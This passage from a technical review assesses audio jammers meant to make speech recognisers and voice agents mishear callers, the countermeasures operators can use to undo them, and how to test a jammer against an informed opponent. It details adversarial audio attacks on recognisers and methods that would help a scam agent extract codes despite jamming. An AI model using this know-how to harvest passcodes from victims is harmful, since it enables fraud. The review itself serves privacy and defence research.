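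The laptop added a delay of 409 milliseconds, which the researchers consider acceptable. This exceeds G.114's 400-millisecond limit even before the network adds any delay. The true delay may be longer, because they attribute the 409 milliseconds solely to the autoencoder's computing time. If so, collecting the speech adds further delay. To keep up, the software must finish processing one stretch of speech before the next is complete, so each stretch must last at least 409 milliseconds. The first sound in it would then go out at least 818 milliseconds late.

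A faster autoencoder would help, but it would probably lower the speech quality. In the researchers' comparison, the autoencoder they chose took 876 milliseconds per clip and scored 3.84 on NISQA, while the fastest alternative took 537 milliseconds and scored only 2.15.

They also tested whether an eavesdropper could undo the effect. Averaging neighbouring samples and reducing the sampling rate made little difference on most services, and on Amazon the method's success rate even rose to around 90%. Passing the speech through the autoencoder again, with or without smoothing or added noise, left word error rates above 100%.

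Detecting the altered speech was easier than repairing it. One detector transcribes the first part of a recording separately and checks whether the result matches the transcript of the whole. Using the first three-quarters, it scored an altered clip as more suspicious than a clean one 88% of the time. A weaker δ reduced this to 74%. These countermeasures did not include training a new recogniser on altered speech.

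### VoiceSecure

In *For Human Ears Only*, Shahid and Roy (2025) put the jammer into a microphone that plugs into the headphone socket or connects by Bluetooth. Their system, VoiceSecure, alters the voice before the phone receives it, so it would also work on ordinary cellular calls and against spyware on the phone. The drawback is that the phone applies all its noise suppression afterwards. The University of Maryland's *New AI Tool Fights Back Against Speech Eavesdropping* describes VoiceSecure as working at the firmware or driver level, before the operating system.

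An earlier version, described in Shahid's *VoiceSecure* (2024), ran on a Raspberry Pi 3 B+, a small and inexpensive computer. It combined several changes that people supposedly hardly notice:

- removing some unvoiced sounds, such as "s" and "f", and frequencies too faint to hear
- playing short windows of speech backwards
- adding echoes that arrive soon enough for listeners to fuse them with the voice
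- shifting pitch and formants in windows shorter than 50 milliseconds, with unaltered speech in between

A search program tuned the strength of each change, balancing recognition errors against a predicted intelligibility score.

VoiceSecure is especially relevant here because it uses echoes, but echoes short enough to fuse with the voice mostly add a constant tone colour, so they may contribute little. Playing windows of audio backwards may not target recognisers very selectively, since Ashihara and colleagues found that it affected newer recognisers much as it affects people. Removing unvoiced sounds is risky for spoken codes, because "six" has only one voiced sound. *VoiceSecure* does not report how much each change contributes.

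The *USENIX Security ’25 Artifact Appendix* (2025), by the same researchers, reports a WER of 52% and "72% intelligibility" for the later version. The second figure is a STOI score of 0.72, not a share of words understood. Listeners also rated clarity, and the researchers conclude that the speech stayed clear. The instructions for reproducing the 52% WER recommend the older DeepSpeech. The evaluation also covered Whisper and wav2vec 2.0, and a designer should look at those results first.

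*SecHeadset* (2025) hides the voice under speech-like noise, which matching equipment at the other end removes, so the transmitted sound doesn't have to be understandable to people. This suits two people who distrust their phone company. It does not help against a scam caller, and a notetaker that receives the cleaned sound could transcribe it normally.

### Predicting what someone will say next

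When the unwanted recogniser is in the same room, the jammer can only add sound, and it has to calculate that sound before the speaker says the words it should disrupt. *Real-Time Neural Voice Camouflage* (Chiquier, Mao and Vondrick, 2021) describes a network trained to do this. The network takes the last two seconds of speech as input and produces half a second of sound to play half a second later. Each calculation takes 14 milliseconds, which leaves time for recording and playback. The network generates a sound that should disrupt whatever is likely to come next, without predicting the words themselves.

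The sound was quiet, with a peak less than 1% as high as the speech's, and the researchers compare it to an air conditioner in the background. It raised DeepSpeech's WER from 11.3% to 80.2%, while white noise at the same level raised it only to 12.8%. When they played each speaker the sound calculated for someone else, the WER fell to 35.0%, which means that much of the effect depended on matching the actual speech. A denoising program reduced the WER to 47.0%, even though they had retrained the network to withstand that program. People made 4% more errors when transcribing the altered speech.

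The results were much weaker on wav2vec 2.0, which was not used in training the network. Its WER rose from 3.8% to 28.0%. Chiquier and colleagues left room acoustics out of the training because they reasoned that strong reverberation already defeats the best recognisers. That is no longer true of ordinary rooms. They tested only a few examples in real rooms.

Xie, Cullen and colleagues (2026), in *Hearing the Unspoken*, added a language model to this approach. Their system transcribes the first one to four seconds of speech, and Llama 3 8B predicts how the sentence will continue. A network then uses the sound and the prediction to create three seconds of interference, 20 decibels weaker than the speech. At its strongest setting, this raised the WER of a large wav2vec 2.0 model from 2.05% to 35.6%, about three times the effect of their reimplementation of the sound-only method.

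Live use would be harder than this figure suggests. The system takes 0.6 seconds on average to produce its three seconds of sound, but some of its best results assume no delay, including those where it beats an attack that has the whole recording in advance. Once the interference starts, the system's own microphone picks it up too, so the system no longer has clean speech for predicting the next stretch. It also trains against the same recogniser it is meant to disrupt.

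### Loudspeakers and distance

A jammer on a call has an easier task when the recording device is at the other end, beside the other person's loudspeaker. The device then receives only the altered voice, along with the effects of the loudspeaker and the room. *Whispering Under the Eaves* tested this by playing altered recordings to Google Assistant, Amazon Alexa and Apple's Siri from distances of 10, 20 and 50 centimetres. The average success rate was 69%, but the researchers played each clip three times and counted the best result. If the three attempts were independent, a 69% chance of at least one success would correspond to only about 32% for a single playing:

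1 − (1 − 0.32)³ ≈ 0.69

At 50 centimetres, even the best-of-three rate was only 53%.

Such tests also need to play unaltered speech as a control, to show how many errors the loudspeaker and room cause on their own. *Beyond Waveform Robustness* (2026) did this for a different method of altering speech, playing 100 utterances through a loudspeaker and recording them on smartphones. The WER was 7.45% for unaltered speech and 78.23% for altered speech, so playback alone accounts for few of the errors.

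Protecting a conversation in the room itself is much harder. Suppose a device picks up the speaker's voice x, applies an artificial impulse response h, and plays the result through a loudspeaker. The recorder receives

x ∗ r₁ + (x ∗ h) ∗ r₂

where r₁ is the room's response from the speaker to the recorder and r₂ is its response from the loudspeaker to the recorder. The first term is the ordinary voice, and the device can't remove it. To bring the direct-to-reverberant ratio down to −5 decibels without help from the room, the loudspeaker's contribution at the recorder would need about three times the energy of the direct voice. The speaker would then hear a loud, late copy of their own words. The loudspeaker could also feed back into the device's microphone and howl. An unrelated or predicted sound avoids the first problem, which makes reverberation and echo poor choices for a jammer that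 plays into a room.

Distance can matter as much as the design of the jamming sound. Without reflections, a sound drops by 6 decibels each time the distance from its source doubles. If the speaker and the jammer's loudspeaker are equally loud at one metre, a recorder half a metre from the speaker and two metres from the loudspeaker receives the speech 12 decibels stronger than the jamming. A person two metres from the speaker and half a metre from the loudspeaker hears the speech 12 decibels weaker than the jamming, and so has a much harder time than the machine. Reflections reduce this difference in a real room but do not necessarily remove it.

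In *Room for Error*, Cullen, Marchant and colleagues (2026) examined such effects for attacks on voice-controlled devices, using more than eight million simulated tests and some in real rooms. Taking acoustics into account increased the WER of Whisper and wav2vec by up to 94.5% in relative terms (for example, from 20% to 38.9%). They also propose separate signal-to-noise measures for how noticeable the sound is and how strongly it affects the recogniser. A jammer's designer also needs separate measures, because the noise level at the listener can differ from the level at the recorder.

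Good results in simulated rooms may not carry over to a real one. *An Integrated Algorithm for Robust and Imperceptible Audio Adversarial Examples* (2023) describes attempts to make a recogniser output a chosen phrase in a real office, where the methods did much worse than in simulation. Only the version designed for reverberation times of 0.4 to 0.5 seconds, which probably matched the office, produced the exact phrase, in 8.4% of attempts. Causing any error is easier than forcing a phrase, but a jammer tuned to one room should still be tested in others.

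### Delay, hardware and sound quality

For a phone call with a stranger, a fixed room effect like EchoGuard's is the easiest to run and adds the least delay, but it works poorly against Whisper. AudioShield is much more effective against current recognisers and would be the better choice if its developers could cut the delay and show that people still understand the words. It may already suit recorded voice messages, where delay doesn't matter. VoiceSecure's external microphone solves the problem of access to cellular calls, and the same kind of hardware could add reverberation.

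| System | Delay added to the voice | Hardware | Evidence from listeners |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EchoGuard | No published figure; about 10 ms is feasible for its reverberation | The user's phone | A survey preferred it to three harsh-sounding jammers; no count of words understood |
| AudioShield | At least 409 ms | Gaming laptop | Quality ratings of 2.9 to 3.6 out of 5; no count of words understood |
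| VoiceSecure | No figure for the 2024 prototype | External microphone; Raspberry Pi 3 B+ in the prototype | Favourable clarity ratings; a STOI score of 0.72 |
| Neural Voice Camouflage | None, because it plays a separate sound | Microphone, loudspeaker and a computer | 4% more errors when people transcribed the speech |

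## How a recogniser's operator can undo the effect

An operator who learns that callers are adding reverberation or echo can remove the effect from the audio, train the recogniser on it, or have the voice agent recover the words during the conversation. Removing a single fixed echo takes a few lines of code. Dense reverberation is harder to remove, and trying to do so can make a large recogniser less accurate. Training is the more serious threat because the operator can generate unlimited natural distortions.

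### Subtracting a single echo

A jammer that adds one echo sends y[n] = x[n] + a x[n − D], where a is the echo's relative strength and D its delay in samples. An operator who knows both numbers can recover the dry voice:

x[n] = y[n] − a x[n − D]

The operator can use each recovered sample to remove the echo from a later one. In the convolution example near the beginning, the dry signal 2, 1, 3 became 2, 1, 4, 0.5, 1.5, with a = 0.5 and D = 2. The operator keeps the 2 and the 1, then calculates 4 − 0.5 × 2 = 3, 0.5 − 0.5 × 1 = 0 and 1.5 − 0.5 × 3 = 0. The result is 2, 1, 3, 0, 0, the original signal followed by silence.

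The operator can find a and D from the cepstrum, which is the inverse Fourier transform of the logarithm of the magnitude spectrum. An echo multiplies the spectrum of the speech by a regular ripple. The logarithm turns this multiplication into an addition, and the ripple's part is

log |1 + a exp(−iωD)| = a cos(ωD) − (a²/2) cos(2ωD) + ...

The inverse transform turns each cosine into a peak. The largest is at the delay D and has a height of a/2, so its position and height give the echo's delay and strength. Voiced speech also produces a peak at the pitch period, usually between 2.5 and 12.5 milliseconds. The peak from an echo after 10 milliseconds could be hard to distinguish from this one, but the peak from an echo after 100 milliseconds is well outside that range. Averaging over several seconds makes the echo's peak easier to identify, because the speaker's pitch changes and the echo does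 not.

The operator's estimate of the echo's amplitude, a, doesn't have to be perfect. If a is 0.5 and the operator uses 0.45, the remaining echo has an amplitude of 0.05, so it drops from −6 to −26 decibels. The calculation also creates a fainter echo, at −33 decibels, at twice the delay. An error in the delay matters more. At 16,000 samples a second, an estimate that is one sample off makes the echo stronger above about 2,700 hertz.

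A designer could exploit this by lengthening the delay by one sample every 100 milliseconds. That lowers the echo's pitch by about a hundredth of a semitone, which nobody would notice, but a fixed estimate of the delay would be off by ten samples after a second. The operator would then have to track the delay or use a method that doesn't depend on such fine timing. Nigam uses only the spectrogram's magnitudes, partly because slight movements of the speaker mainly change the phase.

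A stronger echo is also harder to remove, up to a point. Subtracting the echo multiplies the background noise energy by 1 / (1 − a²), an increase of 1.2 decibels for a = 0.5 and 7.2 decibels for a = 0.9. If the echo is louder than the direct voice, the calculation becomes unstable and its errors grow without limit. Someone with a stored recording can avoid this by working backwards from the end, but a live agent would have to wait for later speech. Listeners would probably find such a strong echo very tiring.

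Feeding the output back into the delay produces a series of echoes, which sounds harsher than a single echo but is easier to remove. The operator can recover the original signal with x[n] = y[n] − a y[n − D], which uses only samples that have already arrived.

### Weighted prediction error

A 0.8-second impulse response has 12,800 unknown values, compared with two for the single echo. If every copy of a jammer uses the same response, the operator can install the software, play a click through it and record all 12,800 values. Even then, exact inversion may fail, because inverting many room responses is unstable at some frequencies, as it is for an echo louder than the voice. A jammer that generates a new response for each call at least forces the operator to estimate the response from the altered speech alone.

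The standard method for this is weighted prediction error (WPE), which relies on late reverberation being predictable from sound that has already arrived. *Single-Microphone Audio Point Source Discriminative Localization From Reverberation Late Tail Estimation* (2026) gives the version for one microphone:

X(n, f) = E(n, f) + Σ G(k, f) X(n − k, f), summed over k = Δ to Δ + K − 1

Here X is the recording's spectrum in frame n at frequency f, E is the direct sound with its early reflections, and the K numbers G(k, f) predict the late tail. The method works as follows:

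1. The software converts the recording into overlapping frames and treats each frequency separately.
2. It predicts the current frame from earlier ones but skips the most recent Δ frames. Speech is itself predictable over short times, as *Microphone Array Signal Processing and Deep Learning for Speech Enhancement* (2025) points out, so without this gap the method would remove part of the voice.
3. It subtracts the prediction. What remains is an estimate of E.
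4. It estimates how strong the dry speech is in each frame, λ(n, f), and chooses the G that minimises the sum of |E(n, f)|² / λ(n, f). Frames where the speaker is quiet count most, because the tail of earlier sounds dominates there.
5. It recalculates λ from the new E and repeats the last three steps until the result settles.

WPE needs no training data and no knowledge of the room. It should also reduce an echo that arrives after the gap, if the filter reaches back far enough. The organisers of CHiME-6 and CHiME-7, two competitions in recognising distant conversation, included WPE in their baseline systems.

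### Neural dereverberation

Neural networks trained on pairs of dry and reverberant recordings can remove reverberation from speech. Some are diffusion models, which start from the reverberant speech plus random noise and refine it in many small steps until it resembles dry speech. *On the Application of Diffusion Models for Simultaneous Denoising and Dereverberation* (Meise, Cord-Landwehr and Haeb-Umbach, 2025) tested this approach with QuartzNet, an older recogniser that had no special training on reverberant speech. Dereverberation reduced its WER from 19.2% to 6.3% on one simulated collection and from 29.3% to 9.1% on another. On real recordings with an average RT60 of 0.7 seconds, WER fell from 21.2% to 13.5%. A jammer that works only on such a recogniser would lose much of its effect.

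Whisper gains much less from dereverberation because reverberation harms its accuracy less. *VINP* (2025) compares several methods on real speech from a meeting room, also with an RT60 of about 0.7 seconds, with talkers about 1 or 2.5 metres from the microphone.

| Processing before recognition | Whisper tiny | Whisper small | Whisper medium |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 24.1% | 7.9% | 5.7% |
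| WPE | 21.4% | 6.8% | 5.7% |
| StoRM (diffusion) | 17.5% | 10.2% | 8.0% |
| TCN+SA+S (neural network) | 27.3% | 12.6% | 10.0% |
| CMGAN (neural network) | 12.9% | 5.9% | 5.0% |
| VINP, best version | 8.9% | 5.0% | 4.3% |

StoRM helped the smallest Whisper model but made the other two worse, even though software that predicts listeners' ratings scored the processed audio at 3.72 out of 5, up from 1.31. An operator therefore can't choose a method by how clean the result sounds.

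VINP does better because it refines the network's output before passing it to the recogniser. The network makes a first guess at the dry speech. The software then finds the filter that best turns this guess into the actual recording, uses the filter to improve the guess, and repeats these two steps, up to 100 times in this test. VINP also estimates the impulse response, which would help an operator whose targets all use the same jammer. The filter in the test covers 30 frames of 8 milliseconds, or 0.24 seconds, so an echo after half a second falls outside it. Extending the filter that far would take about four times as much computation in the repeated steps, which is manageable for a stored recording.

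Bagge, Nymand and colleagues (2026), in *SE-MSB*, found a similar pattern with Whisper small. They measured how much its transcripts differed from those it produced for the clean speech. Reverberation alone caused a difference of about 2%, which stayed about the same after WPE. Their own method, which learns from unrelated collections of clean and reverberant speech, raised it to 5%. Such a method would suit an operator who has recordings of jammed calls but no copy of the jammer, though for now it makes this recogniser worse.

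*When De-noising Hurts* (2025) offers two explanations for such failures. Recognisers like Whisper may already have learned to cope with damaged sound, so cleaning it removes faint cues they use. The processing may also leave artefacts that people do not notice but that are unlike anything in the recogniser's training data. In one of the paper's tests, speech enhancement raised Gemini's errors in meaning from 11% to 58% on speech with added noise. Older systems often benefited from such processing. *When Audio Separation Hurts Zero-Shot ASR* (2026) cites a denoising method that achieved a relative reduction in errors of more than 30% on a benchmark of noisy speech.

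The wrong kind of processing can make recognition much worse. When Meise and colleagues applied a denoising model to reverberant speech without added noise, the WER rose to nearly 80% because the model removed much of the speech as noise. A scammer who leaves an aggressive noise suppressor on might hinder their own recogniser, at least until someone checks the transcripts and notices the errors.

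Reverberation is harder to remove when it is combined with noise. On speech with a lot of both, QuartzNet's word error rate was 68.5% without processing and 72.3% after dereverberation alone. A model that Meise and colleagues trained on the combination reduced it to 42.6%, which is still too high to recover exact details reliably. However, people also struggle to understand speech with that combination.

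A live agent can use only methods that run fast enough. In timings by Bagge and colleagues, apparently for about two seconds of audio, WPE took 81 milliseconds and their own method took 214. BUDDy, a diffusion method that estimates the room response as it goes, took 22 seconds. Anyone transcribing stored meetings can use the slow methods. For live calls, some versions of WPE update the filter as speech arrives, and *CleanMel* (2025) includes a streaming network that cleans the log-mel spectrogram.

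### Training on simulated rooms

The operator can instead leave the audio alone and change the recogniser. The usual technique is augmentation, in which the developer convolves each sentence of transcribed dry speech with a randomly chosen impulse response and trains the recogniser to produce the original transcript. A thousand sentences and a thousand impulse responses give a million different recordings without any new transcription.

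Impulse responses are easy to get. VINP simulated 100,000 pairs of reverberant and nearly dry responses, with RT60s from 0.2 to 1.5 seconds. CleanMel used about 2,800 responses measured in real places, including nearly all of the everyday locations that Traer and McDermott visited. A few of these responses had RT60s as long as 4.5 seconds. Goswami provides separate parts of *RIR-Mega-Speech* for training dereverberation software and more robust recognisers.

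Xie and colleagues used this approach to build Mega-ASR from the open recogniser Qwen3-ASR. They generated 2.4 million clips covering seven kinds of damage and 47 combinations of them. To simulate a large, reflective space, their software adds strong reverberation, removes the lowest frequencies, and then adds a repeating, fading echo with a delay of 0.1 to 0.3 seconds. If the mixing control sets the share of delayed sound in the output, the first echo is 7 to 12 decibels weaker than the voice. The half-amplitude echo used as an example here, at 6 decibels weaker, would fall just outside that range, but the developers could include it by changing one number.

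They trained the model in stages. Its audio layers first learned from clips with a WER below 30%, then below 50% and finally below 70%. They then trained the language model that writes the transcript, followed by both parts together. In the last stage, the model wrote 16 candidate transcripts for each clip and learned to favour those with the highest scores. The score mainly rewards getting individual words right when a transcript has few errors, and mainly preserving the overall sentence when it has many.

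The table shows WERs on the echo and reverberation part of their benchmark.

| Recogniser | Real recordings | Simulated recordings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Whisper large-v3 | 25.3% | 39.9% |
| GPT-4o Transcribe | 15.6% | 28.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 8.8% | 14.9% |
| Qwen3-ASR | 10.4% | 14.6% |
| Mega-ASR | 8.6% | 12.6% |

The training reduced the error rate by about 2 percentage points, or roughly a sixth. This is a modest gain for such a large collection, perhaps because Qwen3-ASR already handled these effects fairly well. The gain was larger in harder conditions, such as one room with a distant microphone and background chatter, where the WER fell from 46.6% to 36.5%.

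An operator could recover more accuracy by switching recognisers than by training one. Whisper made nearly three times as many errors as Qwen3-ASR on the simulated recordings, a larger difference than the gain from training. Some of that difference is probably due to language, because the benchmark includes Mandarin, which Whisper transcribes less accurately. Xie and colleagues also give no results for the same clips without the effects, or for human listeners. Strong echo and reverberation might therefore still work against a widely used recogniser, given Whisper's 39.9% error rate, but the results don't show whether people would understand the speech.

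Training on damaged speech can make a recogniser worse on clean speech. The loss was large in the 1997 concrete-hallway experiment, but Mega-ASR's WER on clean audiobook speech rose only from 1.62% to 1.78%. To avoid even that increase, Mega-ASR uses a small classifier to sort recordings into clean and damaged, and applies the additional training only to the damaged ones. The classifier was right more than 99.5% of the time on new recordings, although the damaged ones came from the same simulator as its training data. An operator could use a similar classifier to detect a jammed call and have the agent double-check everything it hears.

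The central weakness of natural distortions is that developers can train recognisers to handle them. A designer chooses reverberation and echo because people are used to them, but developers can simulate them for the same reason. Developers who don't know that jammers exist still have a reason to train on such speech, because their customers talk in kitchens, cars and meeting rooms. A small-time scammer gets the benefit by paying for the latest recogniser. If developers want to counter a particular jammer, they can run a large collection of transcribed speech through it and train on the result.

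A jammer's designer might respond with effects that no room produces, such as reversed decay, irregular gaps between reflections, or a response that changes several times a second. Current training data probably doesn't include these. Mega-ASR also discarded clips with a WER above 70% because they made training unstable, so its model has had little training on the most severe damage. But the listening experiments showed that people lose some of the advantage they have in ordinary rooms when the effects are unnatural. Once the jammer is public, developers can also train on its unnatural effects, while listeners hear each user's voice for a few minutes at most.

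Changing the effect unpredictably for each call protects against an operator who memorises one response. It protects less against one who trains the recogniser to handle a range of responses. To hinder such a recogniser, the designer would have to keep finding new kinds of distortion that people tolerate, and nobody has shown that many exist.

### Repairing the transcript

A language model can correct many recognition errors from context, either in the finished text or inside the recogniser, as in Mega-ASR. Xie and colleagues had a language model judge transcripts from two benchmarks of noisy and distant speech. Compared with Qwen3-ASR, Mega-ASR reduced the score for missed content from 14.2 to 5.9 and the score for invented content from 18.7 to 11.8. Another score, apparently for errors in key details, fell only from 22.5 to 19.5.

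That difference matters for scam calls, because context helps far more with the general meaning than with a name or a code. Mega-ASR's training may contribute to the difference. One part of its training score penalises a wrong word less if it shares at least half its letters with the right one. "Five" and "nine" share two of their four letters, in the same places, so confusing them counts as a minor error where a transcript spells out digits.

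The last digit of a payment card number is a check digit, calculated from the others, so an agent can detect any single wrong digit. If the recogniser missed one digit in a known position, the agent can work out what it was. A one-time passcode usually has no check digit, but the agent can try the code and ask again if the website rejects it.

### Asking for one digit at a time

In the earlier calculation, an agent with 80% accuracy on single digits had a 60% chance of getting a six-digit code within three attempts if it asked for the whole code each time. An agent that asks for one digit at a time, repeats it back and allows three attempts at each does much better:

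(1 − 0.2³)⁶ ≈ 95%

This takes only about 7.4 questions on average, since most digits are recognised on the first attempt. To keep the agent's chance below 10%, the jammer would have to reduce the accuracy on single digits to about 32% while keeping them understandable to the victim's real callers. None of the room effects covered so far has been shown to do that.

This again assumes that attempts are independent. A speaker whose "five" always comes out as "nine" would be better protected, unless the agent asks for the digit in another form, such as "one more than four". Victims may also become suspicious of an agent that collects a code in this way, though many people are used to similar requests from banks' automated systems. The tests of voice agents in an earlier section showed that current agents often fail to notice or repair a mishearing, but this weakness is in how they conduct the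 conversation, and a scammer could fix it with a stricter script.

### Agents that skip the transcript

Speech-to-speech agents convert sound into numerical representations that a language model processes directly, with no intermediate transcript for a jammer to corrupt. The model can use the whole conversation to interpret an unclear sound without first having to settle on a written word. However, the agent still has to get an exact code right.

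Many of these models begin with an audio encoder from a conventional recogniser, often Whisper's, so an effect that disturbs the encoder could also disturb the agent. When Xie and colleagues used Qwen2.5-Omni, which has a Whisper-based encoder, to transcribe the simulated echo recordings, its WER was 32.6%. That is closer to Whisper's 39.9% than to Qwen3-ASR's 14.6%, but a single comparison cannot show that the encoder is responsible.

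Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *MRMAD*, tested whether audio language models can tell what is wrong with a recording. They gave 18 models a clean clip and a damaged one, and asked them to choose the kind of damage from four options. The test covered nine kinds of damage, including reverberation and echo. The software simulated echo by adding several delayed copies of the sound at regular intervals, each weaker than the last. In other tasks, the models had to say which of two clips was more damaged, or rank three.

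| | Identify the damage | Compare two clips | Rank three clips |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Guessing | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| Best open model on each task | 37% | 61% | 34% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 86% | 91% | 64% |
| Expert listeners | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| Other listeners | 81% | 94% | 88% |

The human figures come from six people and a subset of 168 questions, so small differences between human and model scores mean little. The scores also average over speech, music and other sounds, and over all the kinds of damage. Reverberation was never an option when the damage was echo, nor echo when the damage was reverberation, so the test does not show whether a model can tell them apart.

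A model that cannot identify reverberation may still recognise words through it. Li and colleagues compared how three models represented clean and strongly damaged clips, using six kinds of damage that included reverberation but not echo. In SALMONN, an open model, the clean and damaged representations were almost the same. That explains why it could not identify the damage, but it may also be what a model needs to recognise words in a reverberant room. Qwen2.5-Omni's representations changed more, so it kept more information about the damage and could be more easily disrupted by it. The benchmark did not test whether any model could recognise the speakers' words, so it does not show whether reverberation hinders them.

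A caller can't rely on the agent failing to notice an effect, because the operator can put a small classifier like the one in Mega-ASR in front of the agent. Gemini 3.1 Pro's results suggest that the best general models can already detect many kinds of audio damage without one.

### Testing against an informed opponent

Testing the jammer against a recogniser that has never encountered it measures how well the jammer works when it is released. To estimate how long it will keep working, the designer should finish the jammer, then hand it to a separate team that tries to defeat it. The team should have the software and know how it chooses its settings, but should not know the random values used in each test call. It should be free to subtract echoes, remove reverberation with WPE or a neural method, switch recognisers, and train on speech it has passed through the jammer. The final test recordings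 need new speakers and sentences.

The designer should judge the jammer by the team's best result, reported separately for live calls and stored recordings. On a live call, all the processing has to finish within the second or two that a caller will wait for a reply. It would also help to plot errors against the hours of jammed speech used for training, since a jammer that fails after ten hours is much less useful than one that still works after ten thousand.

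The team should also train a recogniser on speech with steady noise, as a control, for as long as it trains one on the room effect, at a noise level where people understand the two kinds of speech equally well. If the room effect's advantage over noise disappears after training, it came only from the recogniser's unfamiliarity with the effect.

For scam calls, the test should end with a complete agent that asks for digits one at a time, uses check digits and reads details back. It should also include speech-to-speech agents, scored on whether they obtain the right code. Listeners must hear the jammer with all its countermeasures switched on. If the jammer changes its impulse response every second to resist removal, a listening test with a constant response doesn't show whether people can follow the speech.
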